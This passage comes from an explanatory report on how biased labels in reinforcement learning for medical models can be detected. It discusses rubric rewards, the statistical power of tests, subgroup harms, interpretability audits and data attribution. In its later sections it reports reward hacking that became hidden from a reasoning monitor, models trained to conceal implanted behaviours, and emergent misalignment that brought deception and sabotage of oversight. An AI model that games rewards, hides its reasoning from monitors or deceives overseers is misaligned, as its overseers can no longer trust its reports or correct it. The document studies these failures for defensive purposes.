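Another response is to ask for several narrow judgments in place of one overall preference. In *ProMedical* (2026), Geng, Huang and colleagues divide the criteria for each question into proficiency, which covers accuracy and completeness, excellence, which includes empathy, and safety. When they compare two answers, the one with fewer safety violations wins. Proficiency decides between equally safe answers, and excellence breaks any remaining tie. During reinforcement learning the reward is

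$$R = \text{clip}(S_1 + \alpha S_2,\; 0,\; 1 + m) - \lambda S_3$$

where $S_1$ is the proficiency score, $S_2$ counts the excellence criteria met, and $S_3$ counts safety violations. The clip function limits the first part to between 0 and $1+m$, and $\lambda$ is at least $1+m$, so no amount of good content can make up for a violation.

Suppose $\alpha$ = 0.1, $m$ = 0.2 and $\lambda$ = 1.2. A warm, thorough answer with a proficiency of 0.9 and two excellence points gets a reward of 1.1. If it also congratulates the patient on stopping an essential drug, its reward falls to −0.1, which is lower than the 0.4 for a blunt answer with a proficiency of 0.4 and no violation.

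A language model wrote the criteria, and medical professionals corrected batches of 500 and fed the corrections back as examples. GPT-4.1 then applied the criteria and agreed with experts 93.2% of the time. Training Qwen3-8B with the resulting reward model raised overall accuracy by 22.3% and safety compliance by 21.7% on the project's own benchmark. Licensed physicians labelled that benchmark, with a weighted kappa of 0.88, but its criteria came from the same process as the training criteria. The gains therefore don't show whether those criteria omit something important, such as a danger that should trigger the safety veto. The reward model still learns from pairwise choices, one criterion at a time, so a preference for confident wording could influence its judgments of accuracy.

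### Disagreements about values

All three remedies require someone to decide which preferences are mistakes. Two patients with the same advanced cancer may disagree about whether the better answer emphasises longer survival or time at home, and neither is wrong. If a developer treats the less common view as bias, the model will learn to steer everyone towards the other. If the developer instead averages the preferences, and half the patients want blunt answers while half want gentle ones, the fitted preference is zero and the model learns nothing about when to use each style.

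Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should first check whether a label expresses a preference. Some raters have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it. Others form a view on the spot, or interpret "helpful" as informative when the developer meant supportive. A real preference should stay fairly stable when the question is repeated later or reworded. In a well-known medical example of wording effects, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate".

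For 18.6% of prompts in two general datasets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful. Deciding whose labels to keep can therefore change what a model learns, but this result doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Consistency tests also can't distinguish a rater's values from bias, because a rater who always trusts confident-sounding answers will pass them.

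Checking medical facts can partly separate label bias from legitimate preference. Whether an answer gives the right dose, or warns that stopping a drug suddenly is dangerous, doesn't depend on what a patient prefers, so developers can check it separately and not let a high preference rating offset an error. Among answers that pass, differences in tone, detail and attitude to risk may be legitimate preferences. Reassurance is harder to classify because it can comfort one patient and persuade another to delay seeking care.

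## Detecting the effect of biased labels after training

A developer who suspects that biased labels have affected a finished model has little evidence to test that suspicion. The reward rose during training, as it would have with sound labels, and test scores rose too if the test labels came from the same source. The most useful comparison would be with the same model trained on unbiased labels, but no such model exists. The developer also can't tell from a wrong answer alone what caused it. For example, a model that leaves the emergency visits out of a LACE score may have learned this from faulty labels, may have done it before training, or may have misread the note.

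Some warning signs, such as Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap, require a series of checkpoints from the training run, which outsiders rarely have.

### Four kinds of check

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out labels from the same source | Whether the model has learned to match the labels | Any error that the labels share | Part of the original dataset |
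| Independent clinician labels | How often the model is clinically right | Where its errors came from | Clinicians' time |
| Retraining on corrected labels | How much the labels changed the model | Errors that remain in the corrected labels | Training data, code, computing and corrected labels |
| Targeted behavioural tests | Whether the model has a suspected fault | Faults that nobody suspected | Access to the model and a hypothesis |

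When held-out labels come from the same biased source as the training labels, a model can appear to improve while its true accuracy falls. Suppose 40 of 100 patients had emergency visits, the labels omit those visits, and the model always handles the other 60 patients correctly. Before training, the model leaves out the visits for 10 of the 40. After training, it leaves them out for 35. Its accuracy measured against the labels rises from 70% to 95%, while its true accuracy falls from 90% to 65%.

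Scoring the model against independent clinician labels would reveal the 65%. But without the earlier model for comparison, the score would look like that of a mediocre model, and evaluators would have no reason to suspect the dataset's labels. Independent labels would also miss any error that clinicians share with the dataset, such as the old methadone conversion.

Only retraining can establish that the labels caused the difference, and people outside the company that built a commercial model can't retrain it. Even the company may hesitate to pay for a second training run to investigate a problem that no test has shown.

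### How many questions a comparison needs

Two equally good models will rarely get exactly the same score, so a test has to be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one (the test's power). If two models have accuracies near $p$ and answer separate sets of questions, the number of independent answers needed from each to detect a difference of $d$ is about

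$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. For a one-point difference near 78%, this gives 7.84 × 0.343/0.0001, or about 27,000 answers per model. For ten points near 50%, it gives 7.84 × 0.5/0.01, or about 400.

The same formula gives the smallest difference that a test of a given size can reliably detect. The table applies it to four of the tests that Ye and colleagues used to compare their two trained models.

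| Test | Questions | Smallest detectable difference (points) | Difference found (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items answered by physicians | 50 | 28 | 13.5 |
| Items with corrected labels | 887 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| MedCalc-Bench-Verified | 1,100 | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 4.6 | 1.0 |

These limits are too pessimistic for this experiment because both models answered the same questions. A hard question lowers both scores and leaves the difference between them unchanged, so only the questions that exactly one model gets right carry information. If $D$ is the share of such questions, the number needed is

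$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{D - d^2}{d^2}$$

For two unrelated models, $D$ is about $2p(1-p)$, and the required number of questions is nearly the same as before. Two copies of one model that differ only in their training labels should agree much more often. Detecting a one-point difference between them takes about 7,800 questions if they disagree on 10% of questions, and about 3,900 if they disagree on 5%. Even 3,900 is about three times the size of the MedQA test set. A ten-point difference takes about 150 questions if the models disagree on 20% of them.

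The average transfer effect of 0.93 points is hard to confirm because sampling several answers to each question can't replace using a wider range of questions.

Ye and colleagues consider their 50 physician-labelled items enough for the large effects they report but too few for smaller ones. But under the paired formula, with one answer per question, 50 questions give 80% power to detect a 13.5-point gap only if nearly every disagreement favours the same model.

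The difference between these numbers matters because physician review is expensive. At the pace of the physicians who rechecked MedQA (255 seconds per question), reviewing 150 questions once would take about 11 hours, and reviewing 7,800 would take about 550. Checking clinical calculations from long notes would probably take longer.

### Averages that hide harm to some patients

An overall score can stay the same while the model gets much worse for one group. Suppose 5% of the test questions concern a particular group of patients, and accuracy on those questions falls from 78% to 58%. This lowers overall accuracy by one point, which a gain of about one point on the other questions would offset. In a test the size of MedQA, about 64 questions would concern the group. With that many questions, the smallest difference that can be detected reliably is 23 points by the unpaired formula, so a developer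 who checked this group could still miss the 20-point fall.

Label bias often affects only some patients, such as Black patients in the cost-prediction case or men in the case of the faulty kidney equation. At least two studies of reinforcement learning in medicine measured results by patient group, although neither examined label errors. In *EQPO*, Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained models on seven medical image datasets and compared F1 scores by sex and age. They report that the differences between groups grew during training with standard methods. Large groups contribute more of the updates, and a hard case on which every rollout fails contributes none.

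Their remedy divides each group's training signal by the square root of its size times its average reward. If one group is 100 times as large as another and both earn similar rewards, the smaller group's share of the training signal rises from 1% to about 9%. For one model, this cut the largest F1 gap between groups from 0.092 with GRPO to 0.053. For MedGemma-4B, the gap fell only from 0.080 to 0.072.

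This remedy could backfire if the labels are biased. A group may earn low rewards because its cases are difficult, or because its labels are wrong and correct answers go unrewarded. The method strengthens training on that group either way, so it could teach the model the wrong labels more effectively. The fairness scores might not reveal this, because they depend on the labels too. If radiologists' reports omitted a finding more often for one group, a model that copied the omission would score well for that group.

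*Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) compared the quality of generated chest X-ray reports by sex, age and race. None of the 12 comparisons was statistically significant, and the paper concludes that performance was equitable. But the average score (higher is better) was 1.13 for White women and 0.92 for non-White women. A difference of nearly a fifth could matter clinically, and it may have missed significance only because the groups were too small.

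No reinforcement learning study appears to have trained a medical model on biased and corrected labels and then compared the effect across patient groups.

### Tests for a suspected fault

A test designed around one suspected fault needs far fewer questions, because the fault should often change the answers. To find out whether a model ignores emergency visits, a researcher could copy the note about the man with heart failure and remove his two visits from the copy. The correct LACE score falls from 11 to 9, but a model that has learned to ignore the visits will usually give both versions the same score. If a biased model does this 90% of the time and an unbiased one 10% of the time, a dozen pairs would be more than enough to tell them apart. The scoring rule also determines how the answer should change, so a physician doesn't have to label every pair from scratch.

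The same approach can test abstention. A researcher could remove the albumin value from a copy of a note and ask the model for the albumin-corrected anion gap from each version. The model should calculate it from the complete note and decline when the albumin value is missing. The test needs both versions because a model that always declined would pass on the incomplete note. Ye and colleagues similarly argue that a clinical model should refer unanswerable cases to a human but rarely abstain on ordinary ones, since needless referrals would cancel out the time it saves.

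Overestimation is easy to miss with ordinary accuracy, which counts an answer 4% too high the same as one 4% too low. The mean signed error distinguishes the two directions. If a model's dose calculations are 3% too high on average and individual errors have a standard deviation of 5%, the mean over 100 questions has a standard error of 0.5%. The bias is then six times the standard error, even though most of the answers may be within a 5% tolerance.

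Detecting premature diagnosis requires a test that records what the model did before it answered. Murphy and Saenz could calculate the best possible sequence of questions for each of their simulated patients. In one case of severe abdominal pain, that sequence gathers four findings before emergency treatment, but a model trained only on outcomes made its decision after one. They selected this case as an example, so it doesn't show the average difference. But even a model that gathered evidence carefully before reinforcement learning asked fewer questions afterward and did worse on high-risk cases. Murphy and Saenz caution that even the maximum reward doesn't prove a model gathered enough evidence, so a tester needs to check which findings the model requested.

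All these tests require someone to suspect the fault first. OpenAI, for example, had no deployment test for sycophancy before its GPT-4o update. The tests also need a baseline from before reinforcement learning, because the labels may have only preserved a behavior the model already had.

### Comparing the model before and after training

Researchers can also look for changes inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They were studying why GPT-4o, after they fine-tuned it on narrow sets of bad advice or insecure code, began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

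The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into features. Many features respond to a recognisable kind of text, such as sarcasm. They ran the same prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity had increased. They then strengthened each of the top 1,000 in the original model to see whether doing so produced misaligned answers, and found ten that strongly controlled this behaviour.

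The most influential feature, called the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also gave early warning, rising when only 5% of the training examples were wrong and the ordinary behavioural test still found no misaligned answers.

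The method requires the internal activations of both versions of the model, an autoencoder trained for that model, and prompts that bring out the behaviour. For a commercial model, usually only the developer has all of these. Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour looked like, they could reproduce it reliably, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow.

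A label error in medicine would probably be harder to find than a "toxic persona", which is a broad pattern the model already learned in pretraining. There may be no separate feature for using 0.7 instead of 0.9 in men's kidney equations. Successful medical training also changes many features for good reasons. It would be better to compare two models, one trained on the original labels and the other on the corrected labels, as in the MedCalc-Bench experiment, because any consistent difference between them would come from the labels.

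In a wider audit, investigators may not know what they are looking for. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in such an audit by Marks and colleagues, on a model trained to exploit biases in reward models. *AuditBench* (2026) has since tested such audits on a larger scale, using 56 language models with implanted behaviours. Some of the models were also trained not to disclose these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools.

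The agent did best with black-box tools, which only require sending the model prompts and reading its answers. The most effective ones used other language models to write a wide variety of prompts. Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well on their own did not improve the agent's results. The success of black-box tools is encouraging for hospitals and regulators, which may have no access to a model's weights. But the auditor, whether a person or an AI agent, must still know the correct medical answer to recognise a wrong one.

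### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Data attribution works in the opposite direction, from a behaviour back to the examples that taught it. In reinforcement learning, the relevant examples are the rollouts and their rewards. If $B$ measures the behaviour, such as the probability of leaving out the emergency visits, a rollout $y$ with advantage $A$ changes it in one update by roughly

$$\Delta B \approx \eta\, A\; \nabla \log \pi(y) \cdot \nabla B$$

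where $\eta$ is the learning rate and each $\nabla$ is a gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to increase that quantity. The product of the two gradients is positive if making the rollout more likely also makes the behaviour more likely. Adding up these changes over training shows which questions contributed most.

This requires the training questions, the rollouts, their rewards and copies of the model from throughout the run. Ye and colleagues' 300 steps produced 614,400 rollouts for each model. A less demanding alternative is to search the saved rollouts for those that left out the visits and add up their advantages. A large positive total would show that training had rewarded the omission, but not how far the effect spread to other questions.

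Tracing is likely to be most informative when a few examples are responsible for the behaviour. With a scripted error, hundreds of labels each contribute a little and none looks unusual, so a researcher would have to group the results by calculator or formula. Tracing also can't establish that the behaviour is wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin proved for verifier errors that the training record alone isn't enough to determine whether the rewarded answers were correct.

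*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies data attribution to the kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI studied. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Neither is about medical labels, but a trait such as declining unanswerable questions can also become more or less common during training.

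### What a model's written reasoning can reveal

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some label errors would be visible there. A model that had learned the faulty kidney equation might write 0.7 as the constant for a man. A reader who knew the equation would notice the error, but the reasoning probably wouldn't mark the number as doubtful. Omissions are harder to detect, because an X-ray model that had learned to leave out enlarged hearts might never mention the heart.

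Written reasoning can also be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned. Training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model learned to mention shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them.

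Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. During training, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

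If those signs fairly measure the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there would be 126 by the end. Silent hacks would rise from 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would fall only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa present the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

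Medical developers could make the same mistake if a rubric grader scored the reasoning as well as the answer. If the rubric penalized hedging, for example, the model might stop writing that an albumin value was missing but still invent one. The verifier in the MedCalc-Bench experiment scored only the final answer and its format, so it did not penalize hedging in the reasoning.

A monitor that searches a model's reasoning for signs of cheating would not catch the effect of biased labels, even if the reasoning accurately showed how the model reached its answer. A model that follows a biased label is giving the answer it was trained to treat as correct, so its reasoning would contain no shortcut for the monitor to find.

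### Whether wrong medical rewards affect other behaviour

The checks described so far are for errors in medical answers. Wrong rewards in medicine could also change how a model behaves elsewhere, through emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues tested this by using reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini and a version of it without safety training. The training questions covered health, law, car maintenance and programming. For each subject, one grader rewarded accurate answers and another rewarded inaccurate answers or insecure code.

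The researchers then asked the models 44 questions designed to reveal malicious or unethical tendencies, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Models rewarded for wrong answers became increasingly misaligned as training went on, with significant effects in many of the subjects. The effect was stronger without safety training. Some of these models called themselves a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT" in their written reasoning. The model rewarded for wrong health advice was the only one that never reached its maximum reward.

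About ten of the 44 test questions were about health, so part of any change measured in the health-trained model could be bad medical advice rather than a spread to new subjects.

These rewards differed greatly from ordinary label errors. The grader deliberately favoured wrong answers on every question, so the model earned the most reward by being wrong in general. Wang and colleagues suggest that training strengthens personas the model already learned from text, because a character who gives bad advice fits the rewarded behaviour. A faulty LACE script rewards adding up the wrong points, while most other labels still reward correct answers. The model doesn't need a malicious persona to learn this one mistake.

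One of their experiments comes closer to a dataset with partly wrong labels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples that mixed correct and subtly incorrect advice, and some misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was incorrect. For insecure code, it took 75%. The experiment is only weakly comparable to MedCalc-Bench, even though the share of wrong labels there is close to 25%. GPT-4o was imitating whole passages of advice that another model had written to be wrong, whereas the MedCalc-Bench rewards depended on a single number that somebody had intended to be right.

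Nobody appears to have tested whether accidental errors in medical labels have this effect. Asking the 44 questions of two models, one trained on the original labels and one on corrected labels, would be inexpensive. The test should also cover deception. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real programming tasks, and these models scored 0% on the study's main measure of misalignment but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

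A model that does well on such a test could still make medical errors. When the researchers retrained a misaligned model on a small amount of correct health advice, its malicious answers almost disappeared, but it remained more likely to write insecure code than a model they had retrained on secure code. A medical model could likewise behave well in general conversation and still use the wrong formula for a dose.
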